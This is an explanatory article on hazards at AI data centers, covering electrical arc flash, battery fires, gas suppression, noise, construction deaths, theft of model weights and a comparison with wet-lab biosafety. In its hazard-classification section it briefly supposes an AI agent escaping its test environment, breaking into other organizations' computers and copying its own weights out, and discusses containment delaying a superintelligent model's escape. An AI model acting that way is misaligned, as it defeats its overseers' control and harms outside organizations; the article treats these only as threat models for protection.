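# Physical and Security Hazards at AI Research Facilities: Classification and Protection

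## What does an AI research facility contain?

An AI research facility is a place where people develop, train, test or run artificial intelligence models. The term covers both offices, where researchers and engineers write code, and data centers, which are buildings (or more often groups of buildings) full of computers that do the calculating. An "AI lab" such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind is a company, or a division of one, and usually has no laboratory like a chemist's. Its staff work at desks and send commands over a network to computers that may be a thousand miles away.

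Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks these sites through satellite images and permits, counts nearby buildings that run AI hardware as one AI data center if they share an owner or operator. As a rule of thumb, it considers buildings nearby if they are less than 10 km apart.

The company that trains a model often owns neither the building nor the chips. As of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Epoch AI presumes that labs inside larger companies, such as Google DeepMind, rely mostly on the parent company's machines. Rivals also rent to each other. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as the owner of the Colossus 1 data center and Anthropic as its user. Split ownership makes it harder to say who is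 responsible for protecting what. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want their data kept private, the model's owner wants the model safe from sabotage, and the building's operator has to worry about malicious code from its tenants.

The engineers do not live near the machines either. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on data center protection, thought it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert where the data centers are. She added that labs sometimes still kept copies of models on researchers' own laptops, a habit she expected to fade. The people at a data center are mostly technicians, electricians and guards, joined by many builders during construction.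 OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had around 3,000 workers in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. So the people the equipment could injure are largely different from those who can log in to the models.

### From the grid to the chip

The usual measure of a data center's size is the electric power its computers can draw. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest one operating in November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW). For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI expects such estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which here means between 740 and 1,450 MW. The estimate excludes cooling. Epoch AI's default allowance for a company like Amazon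 adds 20% at peak, so the whole site would need about 1,240 MW.

That power comes in through a substation. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of energy storage, recommends that sites needing more than 100 MW connect to the transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries electricity between regions. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives a lead time for grid connection of seven years in Virginia and ten in Tokyo. Some developers therefore build their own power plants, usually gas turbines, next to the computers. Epoch AI says the Abilene site would start on its own gas power and connect to the grid later.

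*Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda et al., 2026) describes the rest of the route. A transformer in the substation lowers the voltage to 480 volts in the United States, or 400 in Europe and Asia. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, which is a bank of batteries with a converter on either side, and through distribution units to the rows of computers. If the grid fails, the batteries carry the load for the few seconds that backup generators take to start. Those generators typically burn diesel, and the plans for one data center in Anthropic's Project Rainier include 238 of them, according to Epoch AI. Most of the fire and shock hazards at a large site come from its fuel, batteries and heavy electrical equipment, which are kept close together.

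The computers stand in racks, steel cabinets about two meters tall. The basic unit is a node, a computer that combines ordinary processors with accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic that AI models need. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). In a common layout, each node fills a metal case, or chassis, and a rack holds roughly eight to twelve of these, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026). Newer designs are denser, such as Nvidia's NVL72 rack, which holds 72 GPUs. Its processors use more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack in a data center without AI commonly uses about 10.

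In a conventional rack, power supplies convert the incoming current to 48 volts DC, and further converters lower it to less than one volt at the chip. This arrangement is reaching its limit because newer racks need so much current. At 48 volts, a 100-kilowatt rack needs more than 2,000 amperes (power divided by voltage), and the one-megawatt racks now being designed would need about 20,000. Lee and colleagues report that the big operators have begun to move to 800 volts for this reason. The change matters to anyone who works beside the rack because the international electrical standard that Lee and colleagues follow classes DC as "extra-low" voltage only up to 120 volts, which includes 48 volts but not 800. Song and colleagues add that the move to 800 volts makes galvanic isolation, the absence of any conducting path between two circuits, mandatory rather than optional.

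Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat, and fans cannot remove it at such densities. A liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and transfers its heat to a separate water loop, which runs to chillers. Some sites then evaporate water in cooling towers, while others blow outside air across the chiller's coils. Song and colleagues put cooling at up to 10–20% of a system's power. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that less than half of a site's power goes to the AI chips themselves. If both figures are right, memory, networking, ordinary processors and conversion losses must also account for a large share.

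Pumps, breakers, chillers and electronic door locks run under their own control systems, which engineers call operational technology to distinguish them from the computers that do the site's main work. This separation is a drawback for cooling because, as Song and colleagues point out, an AI workload can swing much faster than a cooling loop can respond, and the software that schedules computing jobs may run independently of the cooling controllers.

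### The four zones of the computing environment

Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing side of a data center into four zones. They adapted the scheme from an earlier NIST description of supercomputers and published it in July 2026 as a draft for public comment. Each zone is defined by its function, so it need not be a room.

The computing zone holds the accelerators and the memory packaged with them, which are used to train models and to run finished models to process requests. Very fast links connect the accelerators within a rack, and another network connects the racks, so that thousands of chips can work on one job. At this scale, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. Training jobs therefore save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the partly trained model from which work can resume. Each checkpoint is also another copy of the model to protect.

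The data storage zone holds checkpoints, finished models and training data. Cheap bulk storage holds the raw text, images and video, and faster drives supply data to the accelerators. The zone often pulls in data from outside and may share models with outside parties, so it is not fully isolated.

Everything that enters or leaves should pass through the access zone. It checks the identity of users and administrators, and in a center that serves the public it also runs an AI gateway, which receives each prompt, filters it and sends it to a suitable server. Separate transfer machines move large datasets in and out, and Guo and Tomlinson suggest that a high-security center could cap the speed of these connections. They regard the access zone as more exposed than its counterpart in a supercomputer, since it has to accept requests from many more strangers. (They also concede that the gateway sometimes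 sits in the computing zone, for example where AI agents call the model from inside.)

Administrators use the management zone to configure machines, schedule jobs, grant permissions and keep logs, and security staff usually monitor for intruders from it. The zone also connects to the baseboard management controller, a small processor on each machine's motherboard that works independently of the operating system. An administrator, or an attacker who gained control of this chip, could use it to remotely restart a server, change how it boots or replace its built-in software.

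Guo and Tomlinson cover only this computing environment. Their draft excludes the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff, which NIST intends to cover in a separate effort.

### Model weights

Model weights, which are stored in a file, are what an AI company most needs to protect from theft. A model consists largely of these numbers, which training adjusts gradually until the model performs well. RAND, an American policy research institute, described them in 2024 as the "learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities of an AI model". Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable hardware can run the model without its developer. Thiergart warned that they can also retrain the model to remove the developer's safety precautions.

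The size of the file is easy to work out:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter. The number of bytes depends on how precisely the developer stores each parameter. Sixteen-bit formats take two bytes and eight-bit formats take one. Guo and Tomlinson note a shift toward the smaller formats because these save memory and power. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, but open models indicate the scale. The model card for *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each and 5.6 at two.

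One terabyte fits on a drive small enough for a shirt pocket. The Abilene site, by contrast, covers 875 acres, and Epoch AI puts the cost of its construction and computing equipment at $32 billion. A thief who copies a model's weights does not need a facility like this to use them, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Dell, for example, lists one of its commercial servers as a platform for Kimi K3. The theft may also go unnoticed, because the original weights stay in place.

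Unlike the model weights, the building cannot be stolen, but it is very hard to hide because its rows of cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. Someone who wants to harm the company could try to break the electrical transformers or chillers instead of stealing the weights. A facility therefore has to keep the weights secret and the equipment running, and measures that protect the weights may do nothing to protect the equipment.

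### Hazard, risk and the three directions of harm

Several pairs of words are easy to confuse here, partly because engineers, security staff and AI researchers each use them in their own way.

A hazard is a source of possible harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. An 800-volt conductor is a hazard even in a locked cabinet that nobody opens, but the risk depends on how often people work near it, what training they have, and whether the power is on. Similarly, a model's ability to find flaws in software is a hazard, and the risk depends on who can use it and under what controls.

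In engineering, safety means protection against accidents and other unintended harm, while security means protection against people who intend harm. The two can conflict. For example, a door should open for anyone during a fire but stay shut against an intruder. "AI safety" is a wider term that usually refers to how a model behaves and what people can do with it, so a lab with a large safety team may have nobody who knows about electrical burns.

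Containment keeps a dangerous thing inside, while protection against intruders keeps people out. A fence and a guard keep people out but would not slow down a model that sends data over the network. A cap on outbound traffic serves both purposes, because it hinders both a thief copying weights and a model trying to send out its own. Thiergart argued for strong containment of advanced models. She doubted that it could hold a superintelligent one indefinitely but thought it would delay its escape.

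With these terms in hand, the hazards of an AI facility fall into three groups according to the direction in which the harm travels.

- From the site to the people on it. A technician opens a live electrical panel, a fault sends current through the air, and the burst of heat burns him.
- From attackers to what the site holds. The attacker may be an outsider or an insider, a person with legitimate access who misuses it. Thiergart's example was an engineer at Google who took more than 500 documents about chip design.
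- From a model to the world beyond the site. An AI agent, a model that can use software tools on its own, gets out of its test environment and breaks into another organization's computers.

These categories overlap somewhat. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents as possible insiders, alongside employees and contractors, because an agent working in a data center also has access. If such an agent copied its own weights to an outside server, the incident would be both a theft and a containment failure.

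## What can injure people or start a fire in an AI data center?

Most of the things that can hurt someone in an AI data center would be familiar to a factory electrician: high currents, large batteries, loud machines, ladders and fuel. AI data centers are unusual in how much power they run through a small space and how reluctant their operators are to switch it off.

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a federal agency, writes binding workplace rules and can fine employers. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) does research and recommends limits that are not binding. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) is a private organization whose standards become law only where a state or city adopts them, although OSHA often uses them to judge what a careful employer would do. OSHA has no separate rules for data centers.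 According to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Tech Employers’ 5-Step Workplace Safety Guide for Developing and Operating Data Centers* (2026), the agency holds their owners to the same enforcement standards as manufacturers and construction companies.

### Electric shock and arc flash

A shock happens when current passes through the body. Around a tenth of an ampere across the chest can stop the heart from pumping, which is far too little to trip an ordinary 20-ampere breaker. If insulation fails inside a metal pipe or cabinet that isn't properly grounded, the metal becomes live and can shock anyone who touches it. Grounding gives the stray current a low-resistance path back to its source, so enough flows to trip the breaker.

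An arc flash can injure someone who isn't touching the equipment. Nichols, a safety director at the contractor Rosendin Electric, describes it in *Protecting Data Center Workers* as a sudden explosion of energy when current leaves its intended path and passes through the air, often because insulation has failed. The heat can reach up to 35,000°F, according to an OSHA figure cited in CBS News' *Google data center has electrical explosion, causing injuries*. The arc also vaporizes metal, and the expanding vapor creates a pressure wave and throws out molten droplets.

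Engineers measure the danger as incident energy, the heat that reaches each square centimeter of a surface at a given distance from the arc. Bare skin begins to get a second-degree burn, the kind that blisters, at 1.2 calories per square centimeter (cal/cm²). Incident energy rises with the arc's current, grows roughly in proportion to the arc's duration, and falls with distance.

Suppose a panel would deliver 8 cal/cm² to a worker standing 18 inches away, because its breaker takes 0.2 seconds to cut the current. A breaker that acts in 0.05 seconds would reduce this to about 2 cal/cm², which would still burn bare skin. Engineers also work out the arc flash boundary, the distance at which the energy drops to 1.2. If the heat spreads evenly, it falls with the square of the distance, so for the slower breaker:

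boundary = 18 inches × √(8 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 46 inches

An open metal cabinet directs the heat outward, so the real boundary would be farther away.

NFPA 70E, the standard for electrical safety at work, sets out four categories of arc-rated clothing, with minimum ratings of 4, 8, 25 and 40 cal/cm². Nichols reports that some data center tasks call for the heaviest, a full-body suit. But a suit's rating is commonly the energy at which the wearer has a 50% chance of a second-degree burn underneath it. The clothing makes an accident survivable, though it does little against the pressure wave and makes it harder to see and handle tools. Switching off the power removes the source of the arc, so OSHA and NIOSH put it first, according to Facilities Management Advisor's *Worker Safety Hazards of Data Center Construction*. Even Gregg and Hardin (2026), who work for a company that sells protective equipment,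 call such equipment the last line of defense in *Managing Safety in Data Centers When You Can't Power Down*.

OSHA requires employers to de-energize live parts before anyone works on or near them, unless switching off would add to the danger or the equipment's design or operating limits make it infeasible. Parts below 50 volts are exempt if they pose no extra risk of burns or arcs. A conventional 48-volt rack is therefore just under that limit, while the 800-volt racks now arriving are far above it.

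Those racks also use direct current. A DC arc lasts much longer than an AC arc because the current doesn't regularly drop to zero, Chris Butler, a president at the equipment maker Flex, told Fierce Network's *Higher voltage, higher risk*. In an American AC circuit, that happens 120 times a second, and each time the arc has a chance to go out. An arc that lasts longer releases more incident energy, unless the breaker is quick enough to make up for it. NFPA 70E has covered DC for years, although Butler said the NFPA's rules deal only with AC and stop at 600 volts. However, its table for choosing DC protective clothing did stop at 600 volts in the 2024 edition, so an employer with 800-volt racks has to calculate the incident energy instead of looking up a category.

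The best-known arc flash at a working data center happened on August 8, 2022, at Google's site in Council Bluffs, Iowa. The local fire chief told CBS News that the flash burned three workers as they were opening an electrical cabinet. Hanson (2022), in *3 injured in Council Bluffs data center incident*, described their injuries as critical, and Google later told Data Center Knowledge that the three were stable. The accounts disagree on some details. CBS News reported that crews arrived around midnight, while Hanson says noon. ITPro's *Electrical explosion reported at Google's Iowa data centre* places the workers at a substation near the main building. Google said its search engine outage that day was unrelated. Neither Google nor OSHA appears to have published a cause, so it is unclear whether the workers could have shut off the power first.

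OSHA did publish its findings on a similar accident outside the industry. On September 26, 2023, a 22-year-old electrician in Auburn, Alabama, was guiding wires through a cabinet when they hit live parts, causing an arc flash that gave him life-threatening burns. OSHA concluded in *US Department of Labor cites Alabama electrical contractor* (2024) that his employer could have prevented the accident by following procedures the company knew were standard.

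### Lockout/tagout and the pressure to stay online

Lockout/tagout keeps equipment switched off while people work on it. A worker shuts the machine down, opens every switch that feeds it and puts a padlock tagged with her name on each, so that nobody can restore the power while she works. She releases any stored energy, such as in capacitors, and tests the parts for voltage before she touches them. She keeps the key until the work is over. If several people share the job, each adds a lock. OSHA requires these steps for machinery and has a matching set for electrical wiring. Haynes Boone's *OSHA Compliance in Data Centers* (2026) adds that operators should write procedures for particular equipment where needed and update the training when equipment changes.

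Electricians need to cut power to equipment before working on it, which is difficult in a data center because the power system is designed to keep the computers running when a switch is opened. Racks usually have two power feeds, so equipment may keep running on one after someone has opened the breaker for the other. Backup batteries and generators can also restore power automatically.

Cost also gives managers a reason to ask whether a job could be done live. Spreading the $32 billion cost of the Abilene site evenly over five years (an assumption, since the buildings will outlast the chips) gives about $730,000 an hour, though a single circuit accounts for only a small part of that. Even where a second feed keeps the computers running, the site has no spare during the work, so a fault then would cause an outage. Nichols also notes that many data centers keep few staff on duty at night, which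 leaves fewer people to check a colleague's work.

OSHA's examples of infeasible shutdowns include a circuit in a continuous process at a chemical plant, but not computing. A company that trains models would have a particularly weak case for the exception, since a training job can resume from its last checkpoint. An operator serving millions of live users has a stronger reason to avoid interruptions, though it can often move the work to other machines before a shutdown.

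### Batteries and thermal runaway

Thermal runaway begins when a battery cell heats up faster than it can cool down. An internal short circuit, physical damage or overcharging can start it. The heat sets off chemical reactions that release more heat, until the cell vents burning gas or explodes. This heats neighboring cells enough to do the same. The gas is toxic and flammable, and if it collects in a closed room without catching fire, a later spark can make it explode.

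Lithium-ion batteries have largely replaced lead-acid ones in data centers because they store more energy in less space. Electronics in each battery measure the temperature and voltage of the cells and disconnect them if either is abnormal. OSHA advises employers to ventilate battery areas, monitor them for flammable or toxic gases, and provide safety showers and eyewash stations where people handle battery materials.

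NFPA 855 is the main American standard for large battery installations. Its 2023 edition generally limits each group of lithium-ion batteries to 50 kilowatt-hours and requires three feet of space between groups, unless fire tests support another layout. The more power each rack draws, the fewer racks a group can back up. Five minutes of backup for a 10-kilowatt rack takes about 0.8 kilowatt-hours (power multiplied by time), so one group could serve 60 such racks, but only six racks that draw 100 kilowatts each.

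Gas detectors and spacing help only if people also handle the batteries properly. On the evening of September 26, 2025, workers were moving old backup batteries at the National Information Resources Service, South Korea's government data center in Daejeon. The center wanted to move them from the server floor to the basement as a precaution, according to Uptime Institute's *South Korea data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025). pv magazine Australia's *South Korea hit by ‘digital Pearl Harbor’* (2025) reports that a cell exploded after technicians disconnected a battery module, and that thermal runaway then spread across the rack. The Asia Business Daily places the explosion in a fifth-floor data processing room, but Uptime Institute places the first failing battery pack in the basement. Firefighters took about 10 hours to bring the fire under control and almost 22 to put it out.

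Korean press reports at the time mentioned one injured worker, with minor burns. The fire crippled government websites and administrative services nationwide, and they took 95 days to return to normal. The center first estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won, or about $44 million. State auditors later put it at 351.1 billion won, nearly six times as much, because they included costs to society.

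According to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026), the audit found that the original contractor had hired another company, which passed the work to two unlicensed firms. Those firms did not switch off the power to the battery rack. The center knew that outside workers were coming but did not check their licenses. Breaking a live DC connection can draw an arc, which might explain how the first cell failed, but the article does not describe the mechanism. Police searched the center and three firms connected with the batteries within a week. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the ministry in charge later removed the center's director, after police booked him and three other officials for negligence.

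Five months before the fire, the National Fire Agency decided to inspect the building, and an official refused because the server rooms were a security zone. A company with valuable model weights has the same reason to turn inspectors away. Vetting a few inspectors in advance and escorting them would be safer.

The Daejeon center was not an AI facility, but AI data centers use the same kind of backup batteries. South Korea has had other such fires. In 2022 a fire that began in the battery room of a data center in Pangyo, near Seoul, forced a complete power cut. In early October 2025 a fire broke out at a second data center in Daejeon, owned by Lotte Innovate, a day after city inspectors had visited. The Korea Daily's *Fire breaks out at Lotte Innovate Data Center in Daejeon* reports that officials suspected a backup battery there too.

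### Gas, water and people in the room

Operators dislike spraying water on computers, so many server rooms have systems that flood the room with gas instead. Some use nitrogen or argon to lower the oxygen in the air from 21% to around 12 or 13%. Most fires go out at that level, and a healthy person can usually still walk to the exit. Others use chemical agents that absorb heat. These agents are fairly safe to breathe briefly at the concentrations normally used, but flames break some of them down into hydrogen fluoride, which burns the lungs. Carbon dioxide is the most dangerous choice because these systems typically raise its concentration in the room to at least 34%, and a person can pass out within minutes at around 10%.

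The usual safeguards for people in rooms protected by extinguishing gas are an alarm, a delay before the gas flows, and training to leave at once. OSHA requires an alarm before discharge whenever the planned concentration exceeds the safe level for people, and employees must be able to notice the alarm over the room's noise. NFPA 75, the standard for protecting computer equipment from fire, covers fire-resistant walls around computer rooms, smoke detection and extinguishing systems. Haynes Boone says an operator might combine sprinklers for the building, gas for the room and small extinguishers inside the rack.

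Fire-suppression gas works poorly on lithium-ion batteries because the reactions inside the cells keep producing heat without oxygen from the room, and some battery materials release their own oxygen. Water can carry the heat away, but it also conducts electricity and ruins equipment. In Daejeon, the gas system discharged, but The Asia Business Daily called it ineffective. The center asked firefighters not to spray water on the equipment, which gave the fire more time to destroy it. In Pangyo, the operator cut all power so that crews could use water, which shut down servers. An operator should decide in advance when it will accept such an outage, because staff on duty at night will not want to make that decision.

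Some newer designs put batteries inside or beside the racks, where a battery fire could reach the computers and the people working on them. Denser racks do not make the gases more toxic.

### Noise

Fans, compressors, power equipment and diesel engines all make noise in a data center. Nichols says that many work areas stay below 85 dBA (decibels weighted for human hearing), but that a growing number are well above it. Hearing damage depends on both the noise level and the length of exposure, and the two American agencies differ on how much exposure time should fall as the level rises.

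NIOSH recommends no more than 8 hours at 85 dBA, and halves the time for every 3 decibels above that. Three decibels is a doubling of sound energy, so this treats equal energy as equally harmful. OSHA's legal limit allows 8 hours at 90 dBA and halves the time for every 5 decibels. With L as the noise level in dBA:

NIOSH hours = 8 ÷ 2^((L − 85) / 3)

OSHA hours = 8 ÷ 2^((L − 90) / 5)

At 94 dBA, the NIOSH formula gives 8 ÷ 2³, or 1 hour. OSHA's gives 8 ÷ 2^0.8, or about 4.6 hours.

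| Noise level | NIOSH recommendation | OSHA limit |
|---|---|---|
| 85 dBA | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| 90 dBA | 2.5 hours | 8 hours |
| 94 dBA | 1 hour | 4.6 hours |
| 100 dBA | 15 minutes | 2 hours |

A technician who spends four hours a day at 94 dBA is within OSHA's legal limit but gets four times NIOSH's recommended maximum dose. OSHA requires a hearing conservation program, with hearing tests and free ear protection, once a worker's average over 8 hours reaches 85 dBA, which takes about 2.3 hours at 94 dBA. Quieter equipment and enclosures around generators are better than earplugs, which also make it harder to hear an alarm.

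Denser fan-cooled racks make more noise because their fans have to move more air. Liquid cooling can reduce the noise by replacing some of the fans, although the pumps and outdoor chillers still make noise.

### Heat and liquid coolants

Air-cooled servers blow their exhaust into enclosed corridors called hot aisles, where the temperature can exceed 100°F. People who work there for long may suffer heat exhaustion or, at worst, heat stroke. Employers can limit the time spent inside, provide water and cool places to rest, and let new workers get used to the heat gradually. OSHA proposed a heat rule in 2024. Without a final rule, the agency relies on the "general duty clause" in its founding law, which requires employers to protect workers from recognized serious hazards.

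A dense rack with good liquid cooling may be more pleasant to stand beside than an older one, but it needs a faster flow of liquid as its power grows. If water warms by 10°C as it passes through a 100-kilowatt rack, the rack needs about 2.4 liters per second (power divided by the heat capacity of water and by the temperature rise). The one-megawatt racks now in design would need about 24 liters per second. A hose that burst at that flow rate could quickly soak live equipment, which might cause a short circuit or an arc flash.

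The coolant itself is usually less worrying. A common mixture is water with about a quarter propylene glycol and small amounts of chemicals that prevent corrosion and bacterial growth. Propylene glycol has low toxicity, but ethylene glycol, an alternative, is poisonous if swallowed. Some operators instead submerge their computers in oils or in fluorinated liquids, which can produce toxic gas if they get hot enough. The normal safeguards are leak detectors, automatic valves, gloves and eye protection. OSHA's hazard communication rule requires employers to keep safety data sheets for such chemicals and to train the people who handle them.

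Cooling towers may count as permit-required confined spaces, according to Haynes Boone. These spaces are hard to leave and may contain unsafe air or other serious hazards. Before anyone enters such a space, the employer needs a written permit, air monitoring and an attendant who stays outside.

### Work at height and heavy equipment

Workers can fall because cables and pipes run above the racks and much of the cooling equipment stands on the roof. In construction, OSHA requires guardrails, nets or harnesses wherever someone works 6 feet or more above a lower level. In an operating workplace, the threshold is 4 feet. Nichols says the industry has begun to replace ladders with rolling scaffolds and lifts because people misuse ladders and fall.

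Greater density makes racks heavier, though it has little direct effect on falls. A full NVL72 weighs about 1.4 metric tons, enough to crush a person if it tips over on a ramp. Moving one takes proper equipment and a floor that can bear the weight, and OSHA requires training for forklift operators.

### Generators and turbines

A diesel generator produces carbon monoxide and loud noise, and its fuel can spill or burn. The generator can also start without warning or send power back into a circuit that an electrician believes is dead. Operators reduce these risks with ventilation, leak detection, lockout, and switches that stop the generator and the grid from feeding the same circuit. Nichols adds that they need spill plans and materials to keep diesel out of waterways.

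Gas turbines add high-pressure fuel lines, which can leak and cause an explosion. The Texas Tribune reports that OpenAI's Abilene campus has a 360-megawatt gas plant. The plant is roughly 500 yards from a neighbor's house, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners*.

OSHA covers generators that only provide standby power under its ordinary electrical rules, but it applies its stricter rule for electric power generation to plants that supply a site's everyday power. NFPA 37 covers fire safety for both engines and turbines. The amount of generation a site needs depends more on its total power demand than on the density of each rack, though denser racks let a developer fit more demand onto the same land.

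### Accidents during construction

The fires and the Google arc flash described above happened at data centers in use. Many of the recent deaths and serious injuries in the news happened on building sites, where some of the dangers are common to any large construction project.

On June 28, 2025, a 25-year-old worker for an electrical contractor touched a live metal conduit while on a scissor lift at a data center that QTS was building in Fayetteville, Georgia. He lost consciousness and died in a hospital four days later. This account comes from his parents' lawsuit, as reported in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Shoddy construction at Georgia data center killed worker, suit says* (2025). They allege that another contractor, Allison-Smith, used the wrong fittings and failed to ground the cables of a temporary power supply. In FOX 5 Atlanta's *Construction worker electrocuted at Fayette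 County data center*, the county fire chief independently confirmed the electrocution but not its cause. The family's lawyer said that OSHA was investigating. If the allegation is true, the worker's own lockout could not have protected him, because the fault was in another contractor's wiring.

Other cases had little to do with electricity. On October 6, 2025, a truck struck and killed a 28-year-old worker at a site near Lytle, Texas, according to Engineering News-Record's *Worker Identified in Fatal Turner Construction Data Center Accident*. On April 3, 2026, firefighters found a seriously injured worker on a roof 50 feet up at a Google site in LaGrange, Georgia, and lowered the person to the ground, according to WSB-TV's *Worker rescued 50 feet up at Georgia Google data center* (2026).

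The speed of the AI building boom probably makes such accidents more likely. Engineering News-Record's *Data Center Building Boom Brings New Spotlight to Safety* blames labor shortages, high turnover and having several general contractors on one site, which makes it hard to tell who is responsible for safety. Safety is particularly hard to manage when electricians start testing finished systems while builders are still working nearby, because a cable that was dead one day may be live the next. Occupational Health & Safety's *Safe Handoffs* (2026) recommends that safety managers verify workers' qualifications and name the person who announces each change.

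One remedy is to choose subcontractors more carefully. At a data center project in Red Oak, Texas, OSHA and the general contractor, Holder Construction, agreed to screen subcontractors for safety before awarding work, according to Facilities Management Advisor. Those without a written safety program had to adopt Holder's. Similar screening in Daejeon might have kept out the unlicensed firms.

### How often do people get hurt?

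No US agency appears to publish an injury rate specifically for data centers. OSHA received 9,034 reports of severe injuries in 2024, including 7,327 hospital admissions and 2,426 amputations, according to AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026). These figures cover all industries, but only the roughly half of American workers who fall under federal OSHA rather than a state agency.

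Data center injuries are hard to isolate partly because of how government statisticians classify employers. Data centers belong to the "information" sector, whose injury rate fell in 2024, according to OSHA. That sector also includes publishers and broadcasters, most of whose staff never work near a 480-volt panel. An electrician hurt while building a data center counts under construction, and a guard may count under security services.

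Outsiders cannot easily check companies' own injury figures. After TIME (2026) reported on injuries at the Abilene site, Oracle (2026) replied that no worker had died there in a work-related accident and that the incident rate was nearly 2.5 times lower than the industry norm. TIME cited a 2004 study which estimated that official logs omitted between 33% and 69% of work-related injuries and illnesses. Oracle's comparison could still hold, because other builders' logs have gaps too. But if Abilene's logs omitted 69% of cases and the rest of the industry's only 33%, the industry's true rate would be only about 1.2 times Abilene's. Deaths are harder to miscount, but too few occur at a single site to estimate the risk well.

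## How do wet laboratories differ, and how do biosafety levels work?

A wet laboratory handles chemicals, biological material or other physical samples. It has hazards such as electrical panels and ladders, like the sites described above. Most of the accidents at those sites were obvious at once, because people saw the flash or smoke, or the power went off. But a worker in a wet laboratory can breathe in something harmful without noticing, fall ill weeks later and, if it was a germ, infect people who have never been near the building.

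The table compares the physical dangers of the two kinds of site and the main US rules. It leaves out what a model might do over the network.

| | Wet laboratory | AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Main hazards | Toxic, corrosive and flammable chemicals; infectious agents; radiation | High-power electrical equipment, batteries, fuel, noise, heat, falls |
| Who is exposed | Researchers, technicians, animal handlers, cleaners | Electricians, technicians, builders |
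| Can harm spread beyond the site? | Yes. Some infections pass from person to person; chemical and radioactive leaks weaken with distance | To a limited extent. Smoke, fumes and noise can reach neighbors |
| How people detect it | Gas and radiation monitors; for infections, often only symptoms or blood tests | Usually at once, from a flash, smoke, an alarm or an outage |
| Which rules apply | OSHA's laboratory standard, radiation licenses, NIH funding conditions, Select Agent rules | OSHA's general rules on electricity and lockout; NFPA standards where a state or city has adopted them |

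### Chemicals and radiation

Unlike a data center, which keeps large amounts of a few substances, a chemistry laboratory keeps small amounts of many. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Health Hazards* (2013) lists OSHA's classes of health hazard, which include acute toxicity (serious harm from a single dose or a short exposure) and skin corrosion, which is irreversible. Many solvents also give off flammable vapor, which is usually heavier than air and so can flow along a bench to a hot plate, ignite, and burn back to the bottle.

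Chemists work with toxic chemicals in a fume hood, a ventilated enclosure that draws air away from the person in front of it. The National Academies' *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011) advises trained staff to review the plan before an experiment and identify which chemicals could be toxic, which they can look up in the suppliers' safety data sheets.

OSHA's laboratory standard, adopted in 1990, is a separate rule for this kind of work. Researchers change their procedures too often for a fixed list of precautions, so the agency requires each employer to write a chemical hygiene plan. The plan gives operating procedures, names the person responsible, states which experiments need prior approval, and adds protection against carcinogens and other especially dangerous chemicals. The employer must also train staff, keep the fume hoods working, and offer a medical examination to anyone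 with symptoms of exposure. OSHA's exposure limits for individual chemicals still apply.

The standard covers only "laboratory use" of hazardous chemicals, which must meet four conditions. The containers must be small enough for one person to handle easily and safely. The work must involve more than one chemical or procedure. It must not be part of a production process or simulate one. Protective laboratory equipment and practices must be available and in common use.

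A server hall doesn't meet these conditions. Its coolant circulates through fixed pipes, its diesel sits in large tanks, and the technicians who refill them follow the same procedure each time rather than doing chemical experiments. The coolant and diesel fall instead under OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (2020), the general rule on safety data sheets and training. Which standard applies depends on the work people do in a room, not the kind of company that owns it, so an AI company that opened a chemistry laboratory would come under the laboratory standard there.

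Radiation has its own regulators. Biologists attach radioactive atoms to molecules to track the molecules through a cell, and many laboratories have X-ray machines. A US laboratory needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or its state for most radioactive material. Workers at risk of a significant dose wear badges that record it. The federal limit for an adult worker is 50 millisieverts a year, compared with 1 millisievert for a member of the public.

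Radioactive material also weakens on its own. Phosphorus-32, a common tracer, loses half its activity about every 14 days, so roughly a thousandth is left after 20 weeks (ten halvings). Germs, by contrast, can multiply from a few to billions in a suitable host.

### What a biosafety level describes

OSHA has a binding rule on blood-borne infections such as HIV, but none on infectious agents in general. The main American guide is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) first released in 1984. The current edition, the sixth, dates from 2020. According to its foreword, the manual is advisory, its core principle is "protocol-driven risk assessment", and no single document could identify every combination of risks and precautions.

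Biosafety specialists use two scales that both run from 1 to 4. The first is the risk group, which describes a germ. Stony Brook University gives NIH's definitions:

- Risk Group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults.
- Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious, and prevention or treatment is often available.
- Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease, for which prevention or treatment may be available. The risk is high for the infected person but low to moderate for the community.
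- Risk Group 4 agents are likely to cause serious or lethal disease, usually without any available prevention or treatment. The risk is high for the community as well.

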